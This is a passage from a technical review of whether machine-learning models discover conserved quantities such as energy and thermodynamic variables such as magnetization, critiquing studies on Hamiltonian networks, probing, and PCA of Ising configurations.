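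ConservNet found invariants in three artificial data sets, in a predator-prey model and in planetary orbits, using only 2,000 data points per system. For the orbits, it too learned the angular momentum first, and learned the energy only after Ha and Jeong had fixed the angular momentum. Two networks with different losses thus found the same quantity first, out of infinitely many conserved functions, which is some evidence of convergence. But a shared bias toward smooth functions may explain the agreement. Both networks received the same kind of position and velocity data, and angular momentum is a simple polynomial in these inputs, while the energy contains a 1/r term that rises steeply near the star.

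Ha and Jeong also trained ConservNet on 6.54 seconds of a real double pendulum's motion. The output stayed nearly constant for the remaining 1.64 seconds, and maps of it resembled maps of the energy. The result is encouraging for noisy data with friction, but a single trajectory is a weak test because a function that measured only the distance from it would also satisfy the loss. Recordings with different energies would have shown whether the output rises and falls with the energy.

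Ferran Alet, Dylan Doblar and colleagues chose conserved quantities for their usefulness. Their method, described in Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), *Noether Networks*, takes its name from the theorem that links symmetries to conservation laws. One network predicts a sequence of states x̃₁, x̃₂, … from the state x₀. The program then adjusts this network to reduce

Σ |g(x₀) − g(x̃ₜ)|²,

where g is the candidate quantity, and makes the prediction again. The better the second prediction matches the true motion, the better the candidate. A constant g always gives zero, so it causes no adjustment and can't improve anything.

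Alet and colleagues generated candidate formulas from the inputs, arithmetic operations, squares, sines, cosines and adjustable constants. Each constant had physical units, which the program used to rule out formulas, as AI Feynman does. For a simulated pendulum with momentum p and angle q, the program selected p² − 2.99 cos q, where the correct coefficient is 3. The prediction error fell from 0.0563 to 0.0423, compared with 0.0422 for the exact formula. For a spring, the program selected q² + 1.002p², but the error fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0165.

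The units and the cosine are strong hints, so the selection rule is more informative than the formulas. The program also selected energy for a real pendulum, although friction kept it from being exactly conserved. Energy still improved predictions because it changed slowly enough. This fits the view that learners converge on a quantity because they all need to predict well, which does not require the quantity to be exactly conserved.

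### Removing the energy label

These successes seem to conflict with an experiment by Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a small preprint that came out of a course at Yale. They simulated a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring, and trained a network f to minimize

average of (f(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ))² + λ max(0, ε − Var f(s₀)).

Here sₜ is the state at step t. The second term penalizes the network if its outputs for the starting states vary too little, which excludes constant functions. One version added an energy label, a third term that compared f with the true energy at the start of each trajectory, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread.

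| R² with the true energy | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the energy label | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Without it | 0.711 | 0.00056 | 0.00020 |

Bukowski and colleagues conclude that constancy alone doesn't reliably identify the energy, because many quantities are conserved and choosing among them requires the label. They trained only one network per condition and caution that their results need repeating.

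Their explanation is doubtful for the pendulum and the spring. Each system has two state variables and one independent conserved quantity, so every continuous conserved function is a function of the energy E. R² measures only linear relationships, so a nonlinear function of E lowers it, but usually not by much. If energies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, R² is 0.94 for E² and 0.75 for log E. R² would be close to zero only if the function fell about as much as it rose, like (E − ½)², or was flat almost everywhere. The network is unlikely to have learned such a function for both systems.

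More likely, the network found no conserved quantity, because the loss compares only neighboring steps, which are 0.005 seconds apart. The spring oscillates at 3.16 radians per second, so its phase advances by only 0.0158 radians per step. If the network returned the mass's position, which isn't conserved, the first term of the loss would be only 0.0158² = 0.00025 times the variance of the position. ConservNet's loss would use the variance along a whole one-second trajectory, which is about 60% of the total variance. The loss of Bukowski and colleagues therefore penalizes this mistake less than 1/2,000 as much as ConservNet's would.

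A mistake of this kind would also explain the R² values. The pendulum's starting angles and velocities were equally likely to be positive or negative, so a weighted sum of the two has an R² near zero, as with a linear probe. The projectile's energy includes a term proportional to its height, so even a weighted sum could match it fairly well. Alternatively, the network may have found a different conserved quantity for the projectile, such as its horizontal velocity. Bukowski and colleagues could settle the question by reporting how much the unlabeled network's output varies along each trajectory.

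The high scores with the label are also little evidence about conservation. The label gave the network the energy, up to scale and offset, for hundreds of thousands of starting states, and ordinary regression on these values would probably have been enough to learn the formula for other states. Even with the label, a simpler model, which had to find the right weights for a list of terms that included ω² and cos θ, reached an R² of only 0.78 for the pendulum after short training, having learned mainly the kinetic energy. With more data and longer training, it reached 0.9998.

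The preprint's title refers to another experiment, in which a generative network predicted each next state from the current one. The network's pendulum trajectories were accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.00034, but their energy fluctuated 36,000 times as much as in the simulation. The ratio is so large because the simulation's energy fluctuations were only tiny numerical errors. The predicted energy typically varied by 0.023 joules, which is small compared with the range of about 14 joules in the data. Still, accurate short-term prediction did not by itself produce exact conservation.

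### Data with nothing to find

If a learner finds a conserved quantity in every data set, even those without one, it provides no evidence when it finds the energy. Some of the researchers therefore tested their networks on data with no invariant left to find. Wetzel and colleagues trained their siamese network to recognize whether two observers moving relative to each other had recorded the same event. It learned the spacetime interval, −t² + x² + y² + z², on which all such observers agree. When every event had the same interval, accuracy fell from 92% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wetzel and colleagues caution that the network would also fail if there were another invariant that it was too weak to learn. According to Ha and Jeong, ConservNet strongly overfits data without an invariant, so its output is constant on the training data but not on new data.

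Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, made such tests a central part of a benchmark with nine simulated systems. His program, NGCG, trains ten networks to minimize

(average variance within trajectories) / (variance between trajectory averages),

and keeps the one whose output is most nearly constant. It then searches for formulas and applies two tests. The value must vary by less than 1% of its average along a trajectory, and it must vary at least ten times as much between trajectories as within them. The first test alone is easy to pass, since adding 1,000 to almost any small quantity makes its relative variation tiny. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, the formula search produced an expression that varied by only 0.046%. But it varied less between trajectories than within them, so the second test rejected it. Without this test, the program reported a false law.

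Ray reports that NGCG found a law in all four systems that have one and in none of the five that don't. But four of those five systems do have a conserved quantity. His double pendulum has no friction, so it conserves energy. The restricted three-body problem, a light object moving near Earth and the Moon, conserves the Jacobi constant. NGCG missed both quantities when it returned "no law" for these systems. The two fluid-like systems conserve their spatial average, but it is zero in every simulation, so it could not distinguish one trajectory from another. The Lorenz system is therefore the clearest test of a system without a law.

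The reported discoveries have similar problems. For two masses connected to each other and to walls by springs, Ray's example of the best accepted formula is a logarithm of the sum of the momenta. The walls push on the masses, so this sum oscillates, and only a constant function of it could be conserved. The result for the Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star's motion in a galaxy, is much more convincing. The program recovered the exact energy from a list of polynomial terms, although Ray chose polynomials because he knew that the energy was a polynomial.

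## Energy in networks built for mechanics and in ordinary predictors

Programs that search for conserved quantities are trained to find quantities that stay constant, but the training may not succeed. Some networks conserve a quantity before training starts, because their designers built the equations of mechanics into them. Others predict motion without built-in mechanics, and researchers look for energy inside them afterwards.

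### A function that cannot change

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built Hamilton's equations into a network that predicts motion. For positions q, momenta p and a Hamiltonian H, these are:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

An ordinary network for this task receives q and p and outputs the two rates of change. A Hamiltonian network receives the same inputs but outputs a single number, H(q, p). The program differentiates this number with respect to q and p and uses the derivatives as its predictions. Training minimizes

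‖∂H/∂p − dq/dt‖² + ‖∂H/∂q + dp/dt‖²,

where dq/dt and dp/dt come from the data. The loss contains no energy values. To predict a trajectory, the program follows the predicted rates in small steps. Along the way, the learned H changes at the rate

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)
= (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

This proof doesn't use the data. A network with random weights conserves its own H, and so does a network trained on a recording of a pendulum with friction. Conservation in a Hamiltonian network is therefore not evidence about the world.

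The shape of the learned function H can be evidence that a network has recovered the energy E itself. Constancy alone would not rule out E², because E² is conserved too. But the loss specifies both derivatives of H, so a perfect fit determines H up to an added constant. When the one-metre pendulum released from 60° passes 30° on the way down, its energy is 4.9 joules and its angle changes at −2.68 radians per second. The first of Hamilton's equations gives exactly this rate if H = E. If H = E², it gives 2 × 4.9 × (−2.68) = −26.3, almost ten times too fast. The fit can distinguish the energy from other functions of it only because the designers supplied Hamilton's equations and the right momentum.

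Greydanus and colleagues compared Hamiltonian and ordinary networks on five tasks. The test loss measures errors in the predicted rates of change (plus other terms in the pixel task). The energy error is the mean squared difference between true and predicted energy over a long prediction.

| Task | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
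|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.00038 |
| Simulated pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.39 | 0.014 |
| Two bodies under gravity | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.000039 |
| Pendulum from pixels | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |

The Hamiltonian network had the smaller energy error every time, though by less than a factor of two for the simulated pendulum. On the first three tasks, its learned function closely matched the energy apart from an added constant.

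The real pendulum, from Schmidt and Lipson's recordings, had some friction. The Hamiltonian network nevertheless kept its energy roughly constant, and its test loss was almost three times that of the ordinary network. If p is mass times velocity, Hamilton's first equation means that H must be p²/2m plus a function of position. The second equation then makes the force depend on position alone. Friction depends on velocity, so no choice of H can fit such data exactly. The network's fit is therefore more informative than the conserved function, because a good fit is evidence that the motion has a Hamiltonian in these variables.

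A Hamiltonian network can model friction if it is given a different momentum. Rayamajhi and Singal (2026), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, simulated a damped oscillator with friction constant b and used the momentum e^(bt/m)mv, where m is the mass and v is the velocity. The Hamiltonian is then e^(bt/m) times the energy, and it is not conserved. The proof above no longer applies because this Hamiltonian depends explicitly on time. The network predicted the motion, but the researchers had to know b to calculate the momentum they gave it.

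For the pixel task, Greydanus and colleagues combined a Hamiltonian network with an autoencoder with two latent variables. They added a loss term that made the second latent resemble the change in the first from one frame to the next, so the network didn't have to discover that a state consists of a position and something like a velocity. Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues (2021) warn in *SyMetric* that good image reconstruction doesn't always mean that a model of this kind has captured the dynamics.

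### Lagrangian networks

It can be hard to know the right momentum in advance. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by having the network output a Lagrangian L(q, v), a function of position and velocity. For one coordinate, the equation of motion gives the acceleration

a = (∂L/∂q − v ∂²L/∂q∂v) / (∂²L/∂v²),

and training compares this with the measured acceleration. On a simulated double pendulum, the Lagrangian network and an ordinary one reached nearly the same loss, 0.073 and 0.074. But over 100 time steps the average energy error was 0.4% of the maximum potential energy for the Lagrangian network and 8% for the ordinary one.

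Cranmer and colleagues also simulated a very fast particle under a constant force. A Hamiltonian network failed when given position and velocity but succeeded with the correct momentum, while the Lagrangian network needed only position and velocity. They call the particle relativistic, but their Lagrangian is the relativistic kinetic energy minus the potential energy, which is not the Lagrangian of special relativity. The comparison of coordinates is still valid, because the Hamiltonian network has this difficulty whenever acceleration depends on velocity.

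Like a Hamiltonian network, a Lagrangian network conserves a quantity by construction. If L doesn't depend explicitly on time, the quantity is v(∂L/∂v) − L. But the Lagrangian network no longer picks out the energy from its functions. For a mass and spring of unit strength, the textbook Lagrangian is ½v² − ½q², which gives a = −q and conserves E = ½v² + ½q². The Lagrangian

v⁴/12 + q²v²/2 − q⁴/4

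also gives a = −q, as substitution in the formula confirms, but the quantity it conserves is E². A perfect score on accelerations cannot distinguish the two.

Rayamajhi and Singal trained a Lagrangian network on this oscillator. It predicted the accelerations correctly, but its Lagrangian did not match the textbook one. They explain that several Lagrangians can describe the same motion because certain added terms do not affect it. The example shows that these Lagrangians can differ by more than an added term. A network given less information about momentum can therefore describe more systems, but its conserved quantity is less likely to be the familiar energy.

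### Which ingredient improves the predictions

Better predictions from a Hamiltonian network might suggest that energy is a useful concept for any learner. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether energy was responsible for the better predictions. They compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which output rates of change directly, on simulated chains of pendulums and on pendulums made of springs. The test predictions were 20 times longer than those in training.

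| Ingredient | Test by Gruver and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of the learned H | compare energy errors at equal prediction errors | no advantage |
| Symplectic structure | penalize violations of it in a neural ODE | no real benefit |
| Second-order structure | fix dq/dt = v and learn only the acceleration | most of the improvement |
| A simpler function to learn | compare angles with Cartesian coordinates | most of the rest, for angles only |

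*Symplectic structure* means that a patch of states in the space of positions and momenta keeps its area as the states move. In the ordinary space of positions and momenta, this happens exactly when the motion follows Hamilton's equations for some function H. The penalty therefore pushed the neural ODE towards having a Hamiltonian without making it compute one. Even when the penalty worked, predictions didn't consistently improve, and for some systems they became worse.

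*Second-order structure* is the assumption that position changes only through velocity, so the network has to learn only the acceleration. With this assumption, neural ODEs nearly matched Hamiltonian networks on many systems. The remaining gap appeared with angular coordinates. For linked pendulums, the energy formula is much shorter than the acceleration formulas, so the energy is easier to learn. The gap disappeared for the spring pendulums, which were described in Cartesian coordinates.

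The second-order assumption also works with friction, where a plain Hamiltonian network fits poorly. On data from MuJoCo, a simulator for robots and other bodies that touch the ground, Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary neural ODEs on every system tested. Second-order neural ODEs did best.

A Hamiltonian network conserves its learned function, not the true energy. Gruver and colleagues argue that the two can differ greatly even if their slopes are close, which is true over unlimited distances. Many motions, however, stay within a bounded region. If the slopes there differ by at most δ, the true energy along a predicted trajectory can change by at most about δ times the width of the region, however long the prediction runs, but Gruver and colleagues' bound for neural ODEs grows with time. In their simulations the energy error grew steadily for both kinds of network, so the difference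 may matter only in much longer predictions.

A more recent experiment found a larger role for the Hamiltonian when data are missing. Meltzer, Eidnes and Stasik (2026), in *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations*, trained networks on systems in which one body was hidden after the start. The networks predicted the states of all the bodies, but the loss counted only errors for the visible ones. In the fairest comparison, both networks had the rule for how momentum changes position built in. One learned the forces directly and the other learned a potential energy from which the forces follow.

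For two masses on linear springs, the errors were similar, at 0.00073 without the Hamiltonian and 0.00063 with it. For three bodies attracting one another by softened gravity, learning the potential energy reduced the long-run error for the visible bodies from 2.7 to 0.70. When that network received distances between bodies instead of absolute positions, the error fell to 0.00028. But using distances raised the error of the network without a Hamiltonian to about 1,900. The large improvement came from combining distances with a learned potential energy, which also guarantees the conservation of momentum and angular momentum.

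However, good predictions didn't guarantee the right hidden variable. Meltzer and colleagues point out that, in the spring system, shifting the invisible mass by a fixed distance and lengthening its spring to match doesn't change the motion of the visible mass. When their network had to infer the invisible mass's starting position, it found one that fit the data but wasn't necessarily the true one.

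### Readable and used

If a linear probe can recover energy from an ordinary predictor, the energy is *readable*, but the network may not *use* it. The network might store the angle and velocity in a form that makes energy easy to calculate, yet predict the next state without calculating it.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tried to test use by intervention. They fitted a probe to a network's activations h and took the direction û along which the probe reads energy. They then replaced the activation in this direction with its value from another state, the donor, whose activations are h′:

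h_new = h + û(û·h′ − û·h).

The network completed its prediction from h_new. Liao and Cao measured the correlation, over many pairs of states, between the change in output and the difference in energy between the donor and original states. They took a correlation near zero to mean that the network doesn't use the energy, and one near +1 to mean that it does.

For a network that predicted a pendulum's next state, the probe had an R² of 1.00, but the correlation was −0.01. The correlation was +0.97 for a new output head trained on the same frozen activations to report the largest angle of the swing, which depends only on the energy. In the same test on Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters, the probe recovered the kinetic energy of the flow with an R² of 0.92. The correlation was +0.06 for the model's own prediction and +0.85 for a new head trained to report the energy.

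Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses energy. The second half of each comparison is weak evidence for this. The pendulum network was frozen, so the new objective changed only the head. If the head were the probe itself, overwriting the direction would change its output by exactly the difference between the two probe readings, and an accurate probe would guarantee a correlation near +1. The actual heads were separately trained networks, but any head that accurately outputs an energy-related quantity must respond to energy somehow. The +0.97 correlation is therefore little evidence about the predictor underneath.

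The near-zero correlation is also hard to interpret because the output being tested is a single coordinate of the next state. A network could calculate the pendulum's next velocity from its energy and still show no correlation. At the bottom of the swing, replacing an energy of 4.9 joules with 9.8 would change a velocity of 3.13 radians per second to 4.43, and a velocity of −3.13 to −4.43. If both directions are equally common, these changes cancel and the correlation is zero. Reversing a fluid's flow also leaves its kinetic energy unchanged, so the same cancellation could affect Poseidon-B. This explanation fits Liao and Cao's own rule, since they expect no effect when the conserved quantity has no linear relationship with the output. A better test would measure how the intervention changes the energy of the predicted state.

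Redundant copies of information in the network also make the results harder to interpret. Liao and Cao report that the rest of the network undid between 76% and 99.9% of the intervention's effect within one step. They therefore treat their positive correlations as lower bounds, but redundancy also makes the near-zero values less conclusive. Overwriting 5 or 16 directions of the pendulum network at once still had no larger effect than overwriting random directions. This partly addresses the concern about redundancy, although they acknowledge that overwriting more random directions also has a larger effect. Under a more conservative version of the test, the energy-related correlation for the pendulum was only +0.173. For linear momentum they list a value of −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation, so some of the published figures must be mislabeled.

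Better evidence for the claim in their title comes from two networks trained separately on a simulated wave. Energy was linearly readable with an R² of 0.99 in the network trained on an energy-related target, but only 0.13 in the one trained to predict the next state. Here the objective did change what the network represented, at least in a linearly readable form. Liao and Cao also acknowledge that a next-state predictor does not need energy, because the full state already determines the next one and energy adds no information.

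### Correcting a learned invariant

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) intervened over many steps and measured the error of the whole prediction. He used DreamerV3, a world model (a network that predicts future observations so that an agent can plan with them). He trained only the predictive part, on videos of a simulated pendulum, and gave it no angles, velocities or energies.

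After training, he froze the model and reduced its internal state to 12 coordinates z. He then searched polynomials C(z) of degree up to four for those with the smallest ratio of variance within trajectories to total variance, a score similar to Ray's.

From the eight best combinations, he chose the one whose relation to the model's motion most resembled Hamilton's equations. It correlated with the energy at 0.967 to 0.975 in three independently trained models. Choosing by constancy alone still gave about 0.95, so the criterion from mechanics was not essential. The simulator's numerical steps make the textbook energy oscillate by about 12%, so even a perfectly conserved quantity would not match it exactly.

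Bao ran the same search on six untrained models. The best quantity found in each had a correlation with energy between 0.17 and 0.91, and four of the six exceeded the 0.7 threshold he had used in earlier work. Random networks can evidently preserve enough information about angle and velocity for a flexible search to find energy, so a correlation of 0.9 is poor evidence that training taught a network about energy. The trained models differed from the untrained ones mainly in how closely they agreed with one another.

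For a second control, he trained three models on a damped pendulum. All its trajectories end at rest in the same state, so any continuous quantity that is constant along each trajectory must have the same value everywhere. The search's best candidates varied almost as much within trajectories as across the whole data set, with ratios of 0.983 to 0.994, compared with 0.003 to 0.012 for the undamped pendulum. The method therefore doesn't find a conserved quantity in every trained network.

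When the undamped models received real frames, C stayed nearly constant. It drifted when they predicted many steps ahead without new frames. Bao corrected the drift after each step by moving the state back towards the starting value C₀:

z ← z − α(C − C₀)∇C / ‖∇C‖²,

where α sets the strength of the correction. Over 50 steps, the strongest correction reduced the error in the predicted images by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Applying the same procedure to the damped models changed the error by only +0.5%.

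As a further control, Bao held random polynomials constant in the same way, which raised the error by a median of 53.9%. This control is easy to beat, because a random polynomial varies along the true motion, so holding it constant should usually make the prediction worse. Still, on one of the three models, 3 of the 20 random polynomials did better than the recovered invariant, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%. Bao fitted C and tested the correction on the same 52 trajectories, so the small improvements might shrink on new ones.

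The correction could work even if the model never used energy in its own calculations. The simulated pendulum nearly conserves energy, so any model whose predictions drift to the wrong energy could benefit from being moved back to the right one. Bao's experiment is therefore compatible with Liao and Cao's view that predictors don't need energy to calculate the next state. It is stronger evidence that the models learned the state accurately enough for energy to be recovered from it, and that errors in energy contribute to their long-range mistakes.

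The agreement among the three models is also less surprising than it looks because, as Bao notes, energy is essentially the only conserved quantity that a search of any network could find for a single pendulum. A system with several independent conserved quantities would be a harder test, because models could preserve some and lose others.

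## Magnetization, macrostates and other thermodynamic variables

Most of the systems so far had fewer than a dozen state variables. Magnetization, pressure and temperature describe systems with enormous numbers of parts. The usual test case is the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each site of a lattice holds a spin s, which points up (+1) or down (−1), and the energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighboring pairs. If J = 1, neighbors that agree have lower energy, as in a ferromagnet. In suitable units, a configuration occurs at temperature T with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). On a large square lattice, most spins agree when T is well below 2.27, and the ups and downs balance when T is higher. The magnetization M, the average of all the spins, therefore distinguishes the two phases. Physicists call a quantity that is zero in the disordered phase and nonzero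 in the ordered phase an *order parameter*.

### Magnetization from unlabeled configurations

Wetzel (2017), in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, tested whether programs can find M from configurations. He simulated 50,000 configurations of 28 × 28 spins at temperatures between 0 and 5, and gave each program the 784 spins but not the temperature or phase. The simplest program used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most across the data. Another applied PCA after a nonlinear transformation. The other two were an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which penalizes its latent variables as SciNet does.

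All four methods returned a number that was clearly correlated with M. The PCA methods were the most accurate, the variational autoencoder was slightly worse, and the ordinary autoencoder was inaccurate. In 2016, Lei Wang had already used PCA to find phase transitions.

Wetzel then set J = −1, which makes the model an antiferromagnet, where neighboring spins have lower energy when they point in opposite directions. The variational autoencoder's latent variable followed the *staggered magnetization*, an average in which spins count with alternating signs in a chessboard pattern. Wetzel also used the XY model, in which each of 2,744 sites holds an arrow that can point anywhere on a circle. Two latent variables worked best, and the length of the vector they formed followed the length of the average arrow. Two networks could store rotated versions of this arrow and still agree on its length.

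Wetzel chose the number of latent variables to match each model and adjusted the weight of the penalty to suit the problem. The number of latent variables mattered little for the ferromagnet, because a second one stayed close to zero when he added it.

### Why the linear method works

PCA chooses weights wᵢ, whose squares sum to 1, to maximize the variance of Σ wᵢsᵢ. Up and down are equally likely, so each spin averages zero and the variance is

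Σ wᵢ Cᵢⱼ wⱼ, with Cᵢⱼ = ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩,

where the brackets denote an average over the data. The best weights form the eigenvector of the matrix C with the largest eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue is the variance.

The edges of Wetzel's lattice wrap around, so all sites are equivalent and Cᵢⱼ depends only on the displacement r between the two sites. Consider weights that form a plane wave, e^(ikj) at site j. Shifting this wave by r only multiplies it by the constant e^(ikr). Multiplying the wave by C therefore gives back the same wave, times

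λ(k) = Σ C(r) cos(kr),

where the sum runs over all displacements. Plane waves are eigenvectors of C at every temperature and for either sign of J. The correlations only determine their order. In a ferromagnet, C(r) is never negative. Since a cosine is at most 1, no λ(k) can exceed Σ C(r), which is λ(0). The wave with k = 0 has equal weights on all N spins, and its weighted sum is √N times M.

A ring of four spins is small enough to check by hand. Of its 16 configurations, two have all the spins aligned (E = −4), two alternate (E = 4), and the other twelve have E = 0. At a temperature of about 1.82, each aligned configuration is nine times as likely as each one with zero energy, which is nine times as likely as each alternating one. Averaging over all 16 gives a correlation of 10/17 = 0.59 between neighbors and 8/17 = 0.47 between opposite spins. For the antiferromagnet, the first number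 becomes −0.59 and the second stays the same. The eigenvalues are then:

| Weights on the four spins | Variance, ferromagnet | Variance, antiferromagnet |
|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 2.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0, 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ½, −½, ½, −½ | 0.29 | 2.65 |

The uniform wave accounts for 66% of the variance in the ferromagnet, and the alternating wave accounts for the same share in the antiferromagnet.

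The antiferromagnet is a good control because PCA returns a different variable when only the sign of the interaction changes, which shows that it doesn't simply average its inputs. But translation symmetry had already reduced the candidates to plane waves, so PCA only had to select one of them from the data. The autoencoders could have returned nonlinear functions of the spins and still found M approximately, so PCA's restriction to weighted sums probably isn't why it found M.

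The range of temperatures also affects how easily PCA finds M. *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes the usual method of simulating the same number of configurations at each of several evenly spaced temperatures. At infinite temperature the spins are independent, so every eigenvalue is 1 and the variance is the same in every direction. When all 784 spins are aligned, λ(0) is 784 and the other eigenvalues are zero. Almost half of Wetzel's temperature range lies below the transition, so the ordered configurations made M very easy to find.

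### Why temperature did not appear

Temperature varied throughout Wetzel's data, but none of his programs returned it. A configuration's probability depends only on its energy and the temperature, so a single configuration provides information about temperature only through its energy. In the ring, for example, three spins up and one down gives M = ½, while two neighboring spins up and two down gives M = 0. Both configurations have zero energy and are equally likely at every temperature, so the difference in M does not help estimate T.

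PCA cannot find the energy E either. Reversing all the spins leaves E unchanged but flips the sign of every weighted sum of the spins, so E is uncorrelated with any such sum. A linear probe failed to recover a pendulum's energy for the same reason. An autoencoder can compute nonlinear functions, but the energy alone wouldn't help it rebuild the spins, because at any given energy each spin is equally likely to be up or down. Even with identical data, the preferred macrovariable depends on the training goal, since a network would need E to estimate the temperature but M to rebuild the configuration.

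Entropy is even harder to recover, because it is a property of a probability distribution and not of a single configuration. Wetzel's programs recovered the order parameter but not the temperature, which came from the simulation. When he later plotted the average size of the latent variable and the reconstruction error against temperature, both changed sharply near the transition.

### A phase that variance cannot detect

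In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) trained networks on configurations labeled by phase. On the Ising model, the networks reached 94% accuracy for 10 × 10 spins and up to 99% for 40 × 40. In a small version with three hidden units, the inputs to those units became nearly linear functions of the magnetization M during training. A network trained on the square lattice also located the transition on a triangular lattice at a temperature of 3.636, close to the exact value of 3.641. This suggests that the network had learned something like M, which is defined the same way on both lattices, although its training labels had already sorted the configurations into phases.

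The Ising gauge theory is much harder. Its spins sit on the bonds of a square lattice, and each small square contributes −J times the product of its four spins to the energy. At zero temperature every product is +1, so every square has an even number of down spins. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes this model as the prototype of a topological phase, whose order no local order parameter can detect.

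PCA cannot detect it either. Flipping the spins on the four bonds that meet at a vertex doesn't change the energy, because each square that touches the vertex contains two of these bonds and its product stays the same. For any two different bonds i and j, at least one end of bond i doesn't touch bond j, and flipping the four spins at that end reverses the sign of sᵢsⱼ. Every configuration is therefore paired with an equally probable one that has the opposite sᵢsⱼ, so the average ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ is zero. This holds at every temperature, so C is the identity matrix in both phases, and no direction has more variance than any other.

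Carrasquilla and Melko's standard network did no better than guessing on this model, despite being trained with labels. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every 2 × 2 patch, correctly classified all 10,000 test configurations as zero or infinite temperature. To find out how, Carrasquilla and Melko altered the zero-temperature configurations. When they flipped spins at regular intervals, which breaks the rule for individual squares but preserves the topological order, the network classified most of the results as hot. They also cut configurations into four pieces and stitched together pieces from different ones. This disrupts the long closed loops that characterize the topological order but leaves most squares intact, and the network classified the results as cold with high confidence.

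The network had therefore learned the rule for individual squares, not the topological order. Each filter covered eight neighboring bonds, including all four in one term of the energy, and this choice probably contributed much to the network's success. Labels also helped in these experiments. Without them, a learner would have had to find a product of four spins with no help from pairwise correlations.

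### Keeping what is informative about distant regions

Large variance is only one possible sign of a macrovariable. Physicists often study large-scale behavior with the *renormalization group*, a procedure that repeatedly replaces the variables in each small block of a system with fewer variables. Leo Kadanoff's version for the Ising model replaces each 2 × 2 block with one spin, whose value is set by majority vote. For other systems, it can be hard to know which variables to keep.

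Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, let information decide. They divide the lattice into a block, a buffer around it and an environment beyond the buffer. A network computes a few binary variables H from the block and adjusts its weights to maximize their mutual information with the environment 𝓔:

I(H; 𝓔) = Σ P(h, e) log [P(h, e) / (P(h)P(e))].

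The buffer prevents the program from rewarding correlations with immediate neighbors. Two further networks, trained on simulated configurations, supply the necessary probabilities.

For a 2 × 2 Ising block and a single binary variable, the network gave all four spins the same weight, which reproduces Kadanoff's block spin. With four variables, it copied one spin into each. The dimer model, whose configurations are arrangements of dominoes that cover every lattice site exactly once, was a more demanding test. Physicists know from a mathematical mapping that its large-scale behavior depends on quantities that act like the components Eₓ and E_y of an electric field. With two variables for an 8 × 8 area, the network learned patterns for E_y and Eₓ + E_y, so it found both components but did not fully separate them.

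Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added irrelevant spins that were strongly coupled in pairs. A perfectly matched pair would give PCA a direction with twice the variance of a single spin, but the pair contains no information about distant regions. The network gave these spins weights of zero. When they instead trained a network of the same general type to reproduce the distribution of dimer configurations, it learned different patterns, so the result depended on the objective and not just the type of network.

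The two criteria can disagree even about the Ising model. In a long one-dimensional chain, spins inside a block affect the environment only through the two end spins. Koch-Janusz and Ringel calculated that a single end spin is twice as informative as a vote between both ends, and that the information in a majority vote of the whole block approaches zero as the block grows. PCA on a ring of spins would still put M first, even though a chain has no magnetized phase above zero temperature and M therefore isn't an order parameter there. Even on the square lattice, the weights for a 6 × 6 block became concentrated near its boundary.

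Here too, the researchers supplied the temperature. Koch-Janusz and Ringel measured the mutual information at temperatures they had set, fitted a line to the results, and used that line as a thermometer for the coarse-grained configurations. Systems that started below the critical temperature became effectively colder with each round, and those that started above it became hotter. Theory predicts that near the critical point, the difference between the inverse temperature and its critical value grows by a factor of 2^(1/ν) each time the lattice is halved. The exact exponent ν is 1, so a difference of 1% should become 2% and then 4%. Their estimate of 1.0 ± 0.15 corresponds to a factor between about 1.8 and 2.3. The program thus recovered how the effective temperature changes with scale, but it did not discover the concept of temperature itself.

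The method is close to Wentworth's idea that an abstraction is the information about a system that remains relevant far away, but Koch-Janusz and Ringel applied it only over short distances. To save computing time, they limited the whole window to three times the width of the block, so for a 2 × 2 block the buffer and environment together extended only two spins on each side. At a fixed temperature above the transition, correlations decay to zero with distance, so no variable of the block remains informative about arbitrarily distant regions. Below the transition, the correlation between distant spins approaches M², which is 0.83 at T = 2, and one bit of information remains at any distance, which is whether the magnet points up or down.

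The result also depends on keeping the temperature fixed within each training set. If temperature varied between configurations, the energy of a block would provide information about the temperature, and therefore about the energy of every other region, however distant. Wentworth's criterion should then favor energy as well as magnetization. Koch-Janusz and Ringel chose the block, the buffer, the number of variables and a single temperature for each run, and each of these choices affects which variable is most informative, although they describe their algorithm as working "without any prior knowledge about the system".

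### Coordinates for a stretching polymer

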